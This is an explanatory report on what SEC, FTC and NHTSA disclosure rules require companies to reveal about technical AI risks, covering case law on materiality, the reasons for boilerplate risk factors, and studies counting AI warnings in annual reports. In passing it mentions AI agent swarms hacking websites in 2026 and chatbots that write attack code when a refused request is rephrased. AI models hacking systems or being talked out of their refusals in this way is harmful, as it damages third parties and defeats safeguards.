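# What SEC, FTC and NHTSA disclosure rules reveal about technical AI risk, and what they miss

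## What the three agencies can require, and what a technical AI risk is

Three U.S. federal agencies can require companies to disclose information about the dangers of their artificial intelligence systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees what companies tell investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against businesses that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of motor vehicles, including those steered by software. Other agencies have similar powers in their own fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration over medical devices.

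Most of these powers are much older than the technology. Congress created the FTC in 1914, passed the two main securities statutes in 1933 and 1934, and gave the federal government authority over vehicle defects in 1966. NHTSA's 2021 crash reporting order does address automation, but it requires companies to report crashes, not the faults that led to them. The public therefore learns about AI failures through the three agencies largely as a by-product of rules written for other purposes, and these rules can leave out much of the engineering detail.

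### Technical risk and technical specificity

A technical AI risk is a way an AI system can fail or do harm because of how people build, train, test or deploy it. One example is a speech recogniser that mishears some accents because its training recordings contained few of them. A new European law that raises compliance costs is not a technical risk, nor is a rival with a better model, although companies discuss all of these as AI risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) sorts the AI warnings in a sample of US annual reports into legal, competitive, reputational and societal risks. It places technical failures in the societal group, in a subcategory for system safety, failures and limitations, alongside misinformation, misuse and environmental harm.

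Baker Hughes, an energy technology company in that sample, warned that attackers equipped with AI would strike more often. That warning concerns the misuse of other people's tools. But if a developer's own chatbot writes attack code for anyone who rephrases a refused request, the weakness is a technical risk of the chatbot, because its training and testing failed to remove it.

Technical specificity is how far a statement about such a risk goes into particulars. Five questions measure it:

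1. Which system?
2. What failure?
3. Under what conditions?
4. How often, or how badly?
5. With what safeguard?

Suppose that a carmaker's driver assistance software misreads roadworks. (The carmaker and the fault are invented.) Its annual report might carry this sentence:

> Our driving software may contain errors or may not perform as expected, which could harm our business and reputation.

The engineers who found the fault could have written this instead:

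> Where road crews have painted new lane markings, version 4.2 of our lane-keeping software follows the old ones. In tests at night in rain, the car left its lane in 6 of 400 runs. Since May, the software has handed control back to the driver at the first roadworks sign, which cut the figure to 1 in 400.

Both sentences are true. A driver who read the engineers' version could decide to take the wheel near roadworks, and an investor could ask what happens when the sign is missing. The annual report's version is boilerplate, meaning it is so general that any carmaker could use it unchanged in any year.

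Real filings show the same range, though most fall at the lower end. Meta told investors that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", which answers none of the five questions. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, warns of "a lack of transparency of how inputs are converted to outputs" and concedes that neither the fund's sponsor nor the businesses it owns can fully validate the results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat this warning as one of the more concrete examples in their sample. The company identifies a failing and a weak safeguard, but it doesn't say which AI tools the businesses use, what they use them for, or how often the outputs are wrong.

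A vague sentence does not prove that a company hid anything. A carmaker that never ran the 400 tests has no rate to give, so its honest warning would read much like an evasive one. Someone with only the public filing usually cannot tell whether the company lacks the information or is withholding it. A precise disclosure can also omit what matters, as when a company describes a trivial bug down to the version number and leaves out the serious one.

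### What sets off a duty to speak

The SEC protects investors. A company's duties begin when it offers shares to the public. A US company normally files a registration statement on Form S-1 for the offering, then an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports, and a Form 8-K after certain important events. The S-1 and the 10-K both contain a section of risk factors, which are warnings about what could hurt the company or its securities. Companies file through EDGAR, the SEC's online database, and the information becomes public immediately, according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an average of 13 pages of risk discussion in recent filings by Fortune 500 companies. They also note that false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges.

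So investors get plenty of text with legal force behind it, but the disclosure duty covers only what matters to them. A company owes them the material facts, roughly those that a reasonable investor would think important. The roadworks fault belongs in the carmaker's 10-K if it could lead to lost sales, lawsuits or recall costs large enough to matter to the business as a whole. Injury to a stranger counts to the extent that it would cost the company money. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise conclude that harms to society may never appear in annual reports if they are not material to the business, and that fear of liability may discourage companies from admitting technical limitations.

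The FTC enforces consumer protection law and competition law, though the latter has little bearing on AI failures. Its main consumer protection tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Companies do not have to report AI hazards to the FTC, either periodically or after an accident. The invented carmaker could keep its 400 test runs private, as long as its silence did not make its other statements misleading and selling the software was not itself an unfair practice. If it advertised that the car copes with roadworks in any weather, the FTC could act against the claim as deceptive.

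To investigate a company, FTC staff can issue a civil investigative demand, a court-enforceable order to hand over documents or testify. The commission can also study a whole industry under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, ordering companies to answer questions without alleging that any of them broke the law. Either way, the agency can obtain test logs and internal emails. The law keeps most of that material confidential, so the public sees a complaint and a settlement if the FTC brings a case, or a report if a study produces one.

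NHTSA protects everyone on the road, not just people who buy vehicles. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the manufacturers, developers and operators it has named to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers automated driving systems (ADS), which do all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 advanced driver assistance systems (Level 2 ADAS), which steer and control speed while a human supervises throughout. NHTSA issued the order because, before 2021, it had few sources of timely crash notifications, and those were inconsistent across manufacturers. The agency uses the reports to look for safety defects. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles for such a defect must also file a Part 573 report.

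A company must submit a crash report even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it. NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, with personal details removed. Companies can ask the agency to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed to handle, and the narrative of the crash. A reader would use those fields to learn which system failed, under what conditions and how. NHTSA also does not require companies to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the files give crash counts but not crash rates.

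### Four kinds of channel

The agencies' tools fall into four kinds, and the kind does much to determine how specific the result can be.

Companies must make standing disclosures on a schedule or before a sale of shares, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The main example is the risk factors in a 10-K. These disclosures could in principle warn the public about a fault before it hurts anyone and before any official suspects it. But the company writes them, and its lawyers have good reason to keep the wording general.

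Companies file event reports after something happens, such as a crash, a recall or an important corporate event. The reports tend to contain dates, places and products, because the agency sets the fields or topics in advance. They omit faults that have not yet caused a reportable event. The roadworks fault, for example, would not appear in NHTSA's crash data until a car with the software engaged hit something.

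Penalties for false statements, such as those under Section 5 of the FTC Act and the securities fraud laws, apply to what companies have chosen to say. They give a company a reason to test a claim before making it, but also a reason to claim less. For example, a company can avoid publishing a wrong error rate by not publishing one at all.

Officials get closest to what engineers know by demanding documents such as test results, bug reports and emails, which can describe a fault in the words of the people who found it. But officials need a reason to ask and a rough idea of what to ask for, and they don't publish most of what they receive. Across the three agencies, more detailed disclosures tend to be less public. Anyone can read a 10-K, but it is general, while the FTC's investigative files are detailed and confidential. NHTSA comes closest to being an exception, since it publishes recall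 reports about named products, as well as crash narratives for which companies have not claimed confidentiality.

### Companies outside the rules

A private AI developer files no periodic reports with the SEC. According to the SEC, even a company that has made no public offering must register once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, wealthy or professional ones). Any large AI laboratory has far more than $10 million in assets. But Nichols, in *What is the 500 stockholder rule*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, advises that private companies typically do not trigger the requirement, even if they have many stockholders, partly because employees who received their shares as pay do not count towards the total. Private companies that raise money from investors are still subject to securities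 fraud laws, and they usually file a short notice of the sale, Form D, which has no section for risks.

The group of developers this leaves out changed a good deal during 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla have filed annual reports for years. SpaceX joined them in June with an initial public offering (IPO), shortly after merging with xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Ruwitch, 2026) described the offering as the first of three very large ones expected from AI companies that year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Both listed so recently that their fullest account of risk is still the prospectus, the part of the registration statement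 written for investors.

OpenAI remains private. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company had submitted preliminary paperwork to the SEC by 8 June. The SEC lets companies submit a draft S-1 confidentially and publish it only shortly before they begin marketing the shares. Anthropic also submitted a confidential draft, and announced at the time that this gave it the option to go public once the SEC had completed its review. SEC staff may therefore have had a description of OpenAI's risks for six months that the public cannot read. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". By 1 December the expected date was the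 first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). The delay also postpones when OpenAI has to publish risk factors. Until then, investors can read about the company in the filings of listed shareholders such as Microsoft, which have to cover OpenAI's troubles only where they are material to their own business.

The FTC covers most businesses that sell to the public, whether or not they are listed on a stock market, with exceptions for banks, common carriers and most non-profit organisations. It does not impose a standing duty to disclose AI hazards. The closest equivalent is its breach notification rules, which cover leaked health and financial data but not faulty model behaviour.

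NHTSA has authority over vehicles and their equipment, whether or not the company responsible for them is publicly listed. Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, files no annual report of its own with the SEC, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, as listed carmakers must. NHTSA has no authority over other products, such as warehouse robots and chatbots, however many people they harm.

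The gaps overlap most for a private company whose product is a general-purpose model. Ma mentions a series of 2026 incidents in which swarms of AI agents hacked websites, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If a private developer's agents did this, the hack alone would not require the developer to report anything to the SEC or NHTSA. The FTC could demand documents afterwards, but only if its staff had heard of the incident and saw a possible violation of the law.

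| Channel | Kind | What sets it off | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Forms S-1 and 10-K | Standing disclosure | A public offering, then each financial year | The full filing, though a draft S-1 can stay confidential |
| SEC Form 8-K | Event report | Certain important corporate events | The full filing |
| Securities fraud rules | Penalty for false statements | A misleading statement to investors, including those of private companies | The complaint and the outcome |
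| FTC Act, Section 5 | Penalty for false statements; also covers unfair practices | A deceptive claim or an unfair practice | The complaint and the order |
| FTC civil investigative demands and 6(b) orders | Compelled documents | An investigation or an industry study | Little, apart from an eventual case or report |
| NHTSA Standing General Order | Event report | Certain crashes with ADS or Level 2 ADAS in use | Data on each crash, with up to three fields withheld as confidential |
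| NHTSA information requests | Compelled documents | A defect investigation | The request, and those parts of the answer that are not confidential |
| Part 573 report | Event report | A recall for a safety defect | The report |

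## How a known hazard becomes a risk factor in a securities filing

Companies write their risk factors under Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the narrative parts of a filing. The current text, from the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), requires the filing company, called the registrant, to discuss any "material factors" that make investing in "the registrant or offering speculative or risky". The company must explain concisely and in plain English "how each risk affects the registrant or the securities being offered". The rule discourages presenting "risks that could apply generically to any registrant or any offering", and a company that includes them must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors".

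The invented carmaker's sentence about software that "may contain errors" is close to the generic language the SEC discourages. The SEC has known for decades that companies use such language in risk disclosures, yet Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it in many disclosures about AI.

### What the SEC changed in 2020

In 1964 the SEC first advised companies to summarise their main risks, and in 1982 it made this a rule for all offerings, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. It extended the rule to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Paul Atkins, a commissioner at the time and now the SEC's chair, recalled in a speech that he had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). Many companies now write far more, and he called the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

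The 2020 amendment was meant to make risk factor sections shorter and more focused. Companies must now disclose "material" risks rather than the "most significant" ones. The SEC also required headings, the separate caption for general risks, and a summary of at most two pages when the section is longer than 15 pages. Smaller reporting companies, about 43% of domestic registrants at the time, don't have to include risk factors in their annual reports.

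In *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi followed 434 S&P 500 companies through four years of the amended rule. The average risk factor section grew from 12.2 pages to 13.7. Nearly a third of the companies used the "general risk factors" heading every year, and 80 of them put 20 or more risk factors under a single heading in the fourth year. Some of the early growth came from new warnings about COVID-19 and climate, so the amendment may have restrained companies a little, even though their sections got longer.

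The SEC had considered a stronger measure that would have required companies to explain why each boilerplate risk is material to their investors and what management does about it. It decided against this because it thought such explanations would largely repeat the existing duty to explain how a risk affects the company. That reason applies better to explaining materiality than to describing management's response, since Item 105 does not expressly require companies to describe safeguards. A carmaker can explain that faulty software would reduce its sales without mentioning a safeguard such as the car returning control to the driver at the first roadworks sign.

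### From the bug report to the printed page

A description of a fault passes through several groups of people before it reaches the annual report, and each group keeps the part it needs. Companies rarely release their drafts, so the table shows a typical route using the invented carmaker and invented wording.

| Stage | Wording | Detail lost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's bug report | Version 4.2 follows old lane markings at roadworks; left its lane in 6 of 400 runs at night in rain; early handover cuts this to 1 in 400 | None |
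| Safety team's list | Lane-keeping error at roadworks; severity high, likelihood low; mitigated | Version, test conditions, rates, how the safeguard works |
| Company risk register | Driver assistance may underperform on unusual roads | The failure itself, and the existence of a safeguard |
| Lawyers' draft | Our driving software may contain errors or may not perform as expected | The feature and the kind of road |
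| Disclosure committee's final text | The same, "which could harm our business and reputation" | Any sign that the company knows of a particular fault |

Detail about a hazard is first lost through ordinary management. A safety team with hundreds of open faults has to rank them, and directors can't read every bug report. The risk register then removes more detail so that senior managers can compare software errors with strikes, lawsuits and currency losses.

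The lawyers may never see even the register. In each of their reports, Kingsley and colleagues have advised companies to connect risk-factor drafting with internal risk management, which suggests that not all companies do so routinely. Drafters often start from last year's filing and competitors' filings. The SEC observed in 2020 that companies often use risk factors similar to those of others in their industry without tailoring them. A lawyer working this way asks only whether the new fault makes the old sentence false. "May contain errors" is broad enough to cover almost any bug, so the lawyer can leave the sentence unchanged.

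The draft then goes to the disclosure committee, a group of managers who check what the company tells investors. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002 but did not require them. Finance and legal staff usually sit on the committee, but the engineer who ran the tests may not. The committee asks whether the fault matters to the company as a whole and whether someone can support each statement. A rate such as 1 in 400 can lead to further questions about the test track, the weather and the next software version, which the committee can avoid by deleting the number. Finally, the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify the annual report, so they have a personal reason to prefer statements that will still be true in six months.

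The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a maker of network software that hackers had penetrated, let outsiders compare a company's internal documents with its public risk disclosures. The SEC alleged that the two contradicted each other. In a 2018 presentation, for example, an engineer had called the company's remote access arrangements "not very secure", while the public risk factor warned in general terms that hackers might get in. A federal judge dismissed most of the charges in July 2024, including the claims about the risk factor. He found the general warning sufficient and reasoned that describing weaknesses in the greatest possible detail could help attackers. Under his ruling, it is not illegal in itself for a risk factor to be much less specific than engineers' internal warnings. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

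### How courts define a material fact

The committee's test of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's decision in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), in which shareholders complained that the papers for a merger vote omitted facts about the buyer's influence over their company. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing the fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court chose this threshold partly because a lower one might lead managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

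That test works well for facts that are already settled. It is harder to apply to a software failure that might happen, so lawyers turn to Basic v. Levinson (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that whether the talks were material depended on balancing the probability of the merger against its magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". Under this test, even an unlikely event can be material if it would be large enough.

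The Supreme Court has refused to set a numerical threshold for materiality. In Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011), a drug company had received reports that its nasal cold remedy destroyed some users' sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. The Court unanimously rejected that argument. The remedy brought in about 70% of the company's sales, and a reasonable investor could care about a possible link before anyone had proved it. Likewise, an AI developer can't dismiss a failure as immaterial just because it has seen only a few cases.

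But whether a fault is material depends heavily on the size of the company. A start-up whose only product is lane-keeping software might have to disclose the roadworks fault, while a conglomerate selling the same software might not. The largest AI developers have some of the most widely used systems, but any single fault is unlikely to be material to companies of their size.

### A worked example of costs borne by others

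All figures in this example are invented. An AI company worth $400 billion knows that its model has a rare failure. Each year, the failure has a 2% chance of disrupting hospitals and banks that use the model. The public would then lose $50 billion, and the company would lose $1 billion, including losses from lawsuits, fines and departing customers.

In the example, the same company also faces a 10% chance that a new product will be late. A delay would cost it $3 billion in profits, but rivals would earn those profits instead, so there would be no net loss to other people.

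| | Rare failure | Late product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 2% | 10% |
| Loss to the company if it happens | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Net loss or gain to others if it happens | $50 billion loss | $3 billion gain |
| Expected loss to the company | $20 million | $300 million |
| Expected net loss to everyone | $1.02 billion | $0 |

Write *p* for the chance, *C* for the company's loss, *H* for the harm to others and *V* for the company's value. A rough version of Basic's balance is then:

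$$\frac{p \times C}{V} = \frac{0.02 \times \$1\text{ billion}}{\$400\text{ billion}} = 0.005\%$$

Courts don't apply a formula like this, and they also consider facts that no percentage captures, such as whether a failure would reveal dishonest management. The formula leaves out *H*, the harm to the public. If that harm rose from $50 billion to $500 billion and the company's own loss stayed the same, the result would still be 0.005%. Even a certain loss of $1 billion would be only 0.25% of the company's value. The late product's expected loss is 15 times the hazard's, so there is a stronger case for disclosing it, even though society as a whole loses nothing from the delay.

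Harm to others counts in the calculation only if the company has to pay for it. If courts held this company liable for the full $50 billion, *C* would be $51 billion, or nearly 13% of its value, and a 2% chance of that could well be material. Disclosure to investors therefore depends on liability law. Where victims can't show which system hurt them, or a contract limits what they can claim, the hazard affects the share price less and the company owes investors less information about it. Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so damage beyond $400 billion makes no difference to them as owners of this company.

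Some investors would bear part of the $50 billion through their other holdings. For example, a pension fund might also own shares in the hospitals' insurers and in the banks, and would lose money on those. But Item 105 concerns the risk of investing in the registrant, and doesn't require the company to add up its investors' losses elsewhere.

The company would probably still warn that its models "may cause harm", since a broad warning is easy to give. But the materiality standard would not require it to disclose the 2%, the $50 billion or how the model fails.

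### Why broad warnings are safer for the company

Risk factors inform investors, but they also help protect the company from lawsuits over its forecasts. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as projections and plans. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* bars shareholders from winning a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and attached "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors that could cause actual results to differ materially". Companies cite their risk factors as these cautionary statements. Even without cautionary statements, shareholders lose unless they prove that whoever made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. The safe harbour does not restrict cases brought by the SEC.

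Courts sometimes read "meaningful" as favouring specific warnings, as the word suggests. In Slayton v. American Express (2010), investors sued over a forecast that losses on risky bonds would fall. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* describes how the SEC told the appeals court that the company's cautionary language had not been meaningful. The court agreed, noting that the company had kept the same wording while its situation changed. American Express won anyway, because the investors had not adequately alleged that it knew the forecast was false. Other rulings favour broad warnings. In Harris v. Ivax (1999), a different appeals court held that a company need not have warned of the exact factor that later upset its forecast if it had warned of risks of similar significance. This favours companies that list many general dangers, because the list has a good chance of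 including such a risk.

The safe harbour also protects forecasts but not test results, which are more useful to anyone who wants technical detail. It covers "We expect our software to reduce crashes next year" but not "The car left its lane in 6 of 400 runs", because the second is a statement about the past. A company therefore gives up protection if it replaces a vague prediction with a test result.

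The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, unless the SEC changes this by rule. Companies going public can still use "bespeaks caution", an older defence developed by judges, under which sufficient warnings can protect a forecast. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, notes that both public and private companies can rely on this defence. So lawyers drafting a prospectus have the same reason to add warnings, but less certainty about how a court will treat them.

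Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* points to more stringent liability for errors and omissions in the registration statements companies use to sell shares. Under the main provision, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can generally recover losses from the company if the statement contained a material error or left out a material fact it was required to include. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, which puts the theoretical maximum for Anthropic's November 2026 offering at $81.3 billion.

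Under Section 11, a company risks liability both for leaving out a material hazard and for stating a failure rate that turns out to be wrong. A broad warning reduces both risks because it mentions the hazard without giving a number that could be wrong. The prospectuses that AI developers published in 2026 were written under these stricter rules, which give their lawyers a reason to mention more hazards but not necessarily to describe them better.

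A company is less exposed to investor lawsuits if its annual report omits a hazard than if it describes the hazard misleadingly. Macquarie Infrastructure had a subsidiary that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and international shipping rules were about to restrict the oil's use. Macquarie didn't discuss this threat in its filings, and its shares fell by about 41% when it later announced a drop in storage contracts. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements to investors, even where another SEC rule required disclosure. They can sue only over a half-truth, meaning a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. The SEC itself can still enforce its disclosure rules.

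Macquarie concerned a rule on known trends, but its reasoning extends to Item 105. If the carmaker never mentions roadworks in its annual report, that is a pure omission, and investors have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b). If it says in the report that the software handles difficult roads well, they may have a claim based on a half-truth. Each further statement about safety is another that the omitted facts could make misleading. A company that names one fault also risks readers assuming there are no others.

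Besides plaintiffs, the company worries about competitors, who could use published test results to advertise against it, and attackers, who could use a detailed account of how a chatbot's safeguards fail. The risk of attack is a serious reason to withhold those details, as the judge in SolarWinds recognised for network security. It's a weaker reason to withhold a failure rate or the fact that a fix is incomplete, since an attacker couldn't learn what to type from either.

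Before the 2020 amendment, several respondents told the SEC that long risk factor sections help to limit legal exposure. The SEC also cited a 2019 study by Anne Beatty and colleagues, who found that the word count of these sections grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, while the rest of the annual report grew by about 10%. They argued that rising litigation risk had led companies to disclose more risks that were immaterial.

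### When the risk has already happened

A general warning creates legal risk for the company when it presents a past event as only a possibility. The two leading cases, both about technology companies, come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and much of the western US.

In March 2018, Google found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would attract regulators' attention, and Google fixed the bug without announcing it. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which warned that privacy failures could hurt the business. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed,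 holding that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. This applied even though Google had fixed the bug, because a three-year exposure could still damage users' trust. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the lawsuit.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, improperly obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and Facebook learned of the misuse in 2015. Its annual report for 2016 still described improper use of data by third parties as something that might happen. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the warning could still be misleading. One judge dissented on this point, reasoning that a warning about future business harm doesn't imply that no misuse has taken place.

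The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard argument in November 2024, but later that month it dismissed the case without ruling, saying only that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The decision therefore stands in the Ninth Circuit, where many AI developers have their headquarters. Courts elsewhere can be more lenient. The Sixth Circuit, in an unpublished 2015 decision involving the restaurant company Yum! Brands, treated risk factors as statements about the future that don't tell investors whether a risk has already materialised.

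These rulings force some disclosure, since a careful company now has to ask its engineers whether the hazard it warns of has already occurred. But drafters can often comply by adding a few words. The carmaker could write that its software "has in the past contained, and may in the future contain, errors". Investors would learn that something had gone wrong, but not what, when or how often. To show that this wording was also misleading, they would need to argue that the particular fault was important enough to make the general admission a half-truth.

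### The case for a general rule

Item 105 is meant to help investors price securities, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed safety rule. For pricing, investors need to know about losses to the company rather than losses to everyone. A list of every known bug would leave most investors worse informed, because they could not tell which bugs mattered.

Boilerplate risk factors do little even to help investors price shares. Investors who read that software errors "could harm our business" have no basis for raising or lowering their estimate of the shares' value. A rule that produced fewer, more specific risk factors would serve investors better.

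The better defence of Item 105 is that it doesn't go out of date when technology changes. It is principles-based, which means that each company decides what is material and how to describe it, instead of filling in prescribed fields. AI warnings spread through annual reports without any SEC rule on AI, whereas a form written for the image classifiers of 2015 would have had no field for an agent that takes actions on its own. The SEC makes a similar argument, citing its staff's 2020 finding that companies generally gave detailed accounts of COVID-19's effects on cash, supply chains and workers' health under principles-based rules.

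COVID-19 is a favourable test for flexible rules, however. Everyone knew about the pandemic, and a company that admitted to closed factories revealed little that its competitors weren't also admitting. SEC staff had published guidance encouraging companies to assess the effects and update their disclosures. When one company's model has an undisclosed fault, its managers may be the only people who know enough to judge whether the fault is material. The SEC's review of the research cites a study of accounting errors in which managers applied qualitative considerations inconsistently and sometimes left out those that pointed towards materiality. The evidence supports the claim that flexible rules bring new topics into filings, but it gives much less reason to expect them to bring out unwelcome details about those topics.

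### Whether the law forbids specific warnings

Item 105 and these cases allow the carmaker to print the engineers' version, which is only three sentences long and so meets the instruction to be concise. Secrecy laws or contracts may bar a company from disclosing particular facts, such as those about a military customer, but they don't explain why it would omit the failure rate of a consumer product. The SEC has repeatedly asked companies to write more specifically. In 2024 Gary Gensler, then its chair, called for AI "disclosures particularized to the company". Lawyers give similar advice. JD Supra's *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era* warns against a "kitchen sink" approach that hides real risks among improbable ones.

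The penalties for ignoring this advice are light. According to JD Supra, SEC staff sometimes comment on vague or generic captions when they review a filing, and the company can then rewrite them. When one respondent worried in 2020 that warnings under the "General Risk Factors" caption might lose safe harbour protection, the SEC replied that the caption alone should not affect it. This removed a possible reason for companies to write more specifically. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that litigation over AI disclosures was still limited in January 2026. The SEC's cases had mainly concerned fraudulent schemes and exaggerated claims about AI, not the ordinary risk disclosures of large companies.

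The law permits and even calls for specific warnings, but it rarely penalizes vague ones. SEC Chair Atkins also thinks Item 105, which already discourages generic risk factors, is probably not to blame for their length, and he asks whether their main purpose is to inform investors or to defend against lawsuits. His May 2026 *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* described a wider reform of Regulation S-K as still to come. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would rewrite the rules on executives' pay but would not amend Item 105.

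## What studies of annual reports have measured

Between 2020 and 2024, AI went from a rare subject to a common one in the risk factors of US annual reports. Several groups of researchers have counted these warnings, and all found a steep rise. Fewer have measured how specific the warnings are, which is harder because a computer can search for a word much more reliably than it can judge whether a sentence is informative.

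### Counting the warnings

In the broadest count, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched over 30,000 10-K filings from more than 7,000 companies for the reporting years 2020 to 2024. Their software split each filing into its standard sections and looked for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake". It found over 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences.

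The researchers read a random sample of 385 matches and found two that did not concern AI. They estimated with 95% confidence that at least 98.78% of all the matches were genuine. The sample did not include warnings the search had missed, such as one about "our algorithms" that used none of the keywords, so the true number of warnings is probably somewhat higher.

The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the growth after 2022. The warnings were still short, averaging 2.7 different sentences per company for 2024 in a part of the filing that runs to 13 pages at the largest companies. About 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the section describing their business, while 7% did the reverse. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that even companies for which AI is not a core activity see significant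 risks in it. But drafters copying a fashionable warning from other companies' filings could also produce this pattern, and a keyword count can't show which explanation is correct.

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. It used annual reports filed by mid-August 2025, most of which covered 2024. The most useful series for reports covering 2025 is in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which uses filings up to the end of September 2026. It tracks 328 companies that file with the SEC and had been involved in at least one publicly recorded AI incident. When 2022 ended, only 13% of these companies had a current filing that warned of some harm from AI. Two years later the share was 46%, and by the third quarter of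 2026 it had reached 57%.

Mentions of AI risk also rose in British companies' annual reports. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 listed companies. They found mentions of AI risk in 2.8% of the reports published in 2020 and 41.2% of those published in 2025. The share was 66.4% among 339 reports collected by April 2026, but companies that report early in the year may not be typical.

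| Study | Companies | What counts as a warning | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All companies filing a 10-K | An AI keyword in the risk factors | 4% (for 2020) | 43% (for 2024) |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | AI named as a material risk | 12% (2023) | 72% (2025) |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 328 companies linked to AI incidents | A risk factor that names a type of AI harm | 13% (end of 2022) | 57% (third quarter of 2026) |
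| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies | A danger attributed to AI | 2.8% (2020) | 41.2% (2025) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because large companies warn more often than small ones and a keyword is easier to find than a described harm. Smaller reviews identify more topics but don't report rates. Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer, read the 10-Ks of 26 large companies for fiscal 2025 and reported AI risks in all ten industries they examined. They called some of the banks' disclosures "granular" but didn't say how they judged this.

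### What companies warn about

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analyzed what 50 companies wrote about AI in the risk factors of their filings for 2024. The sample included 20 companies chosen at random, the 10 largest listed US technology companies, and 20 chosen at random from those that had just mentioned AI risk for the first time and did not mention AI when describing their business. The risk factors contained 495 sentences about AI. The researchers removed headings and remarks that named no risk, which left 444.

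Two annotators labelled every sentence independently, and a sentence could have several labels. The table shows the share of cases in which they agreed and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). It also shows the published averages for sentences per filing.

| Type of risk | Agreement | Kappa | Sentences per filing, overall | Sentences per filing, top technology companies |
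|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90% | 0.80 | 11 | 17 |
| Competitive | 82% | 0.60 | 8 | 11 |
| Societal, including technical failures | 93% | 0.82 | 5 | 8 |
| Reputational | 95.5% | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |

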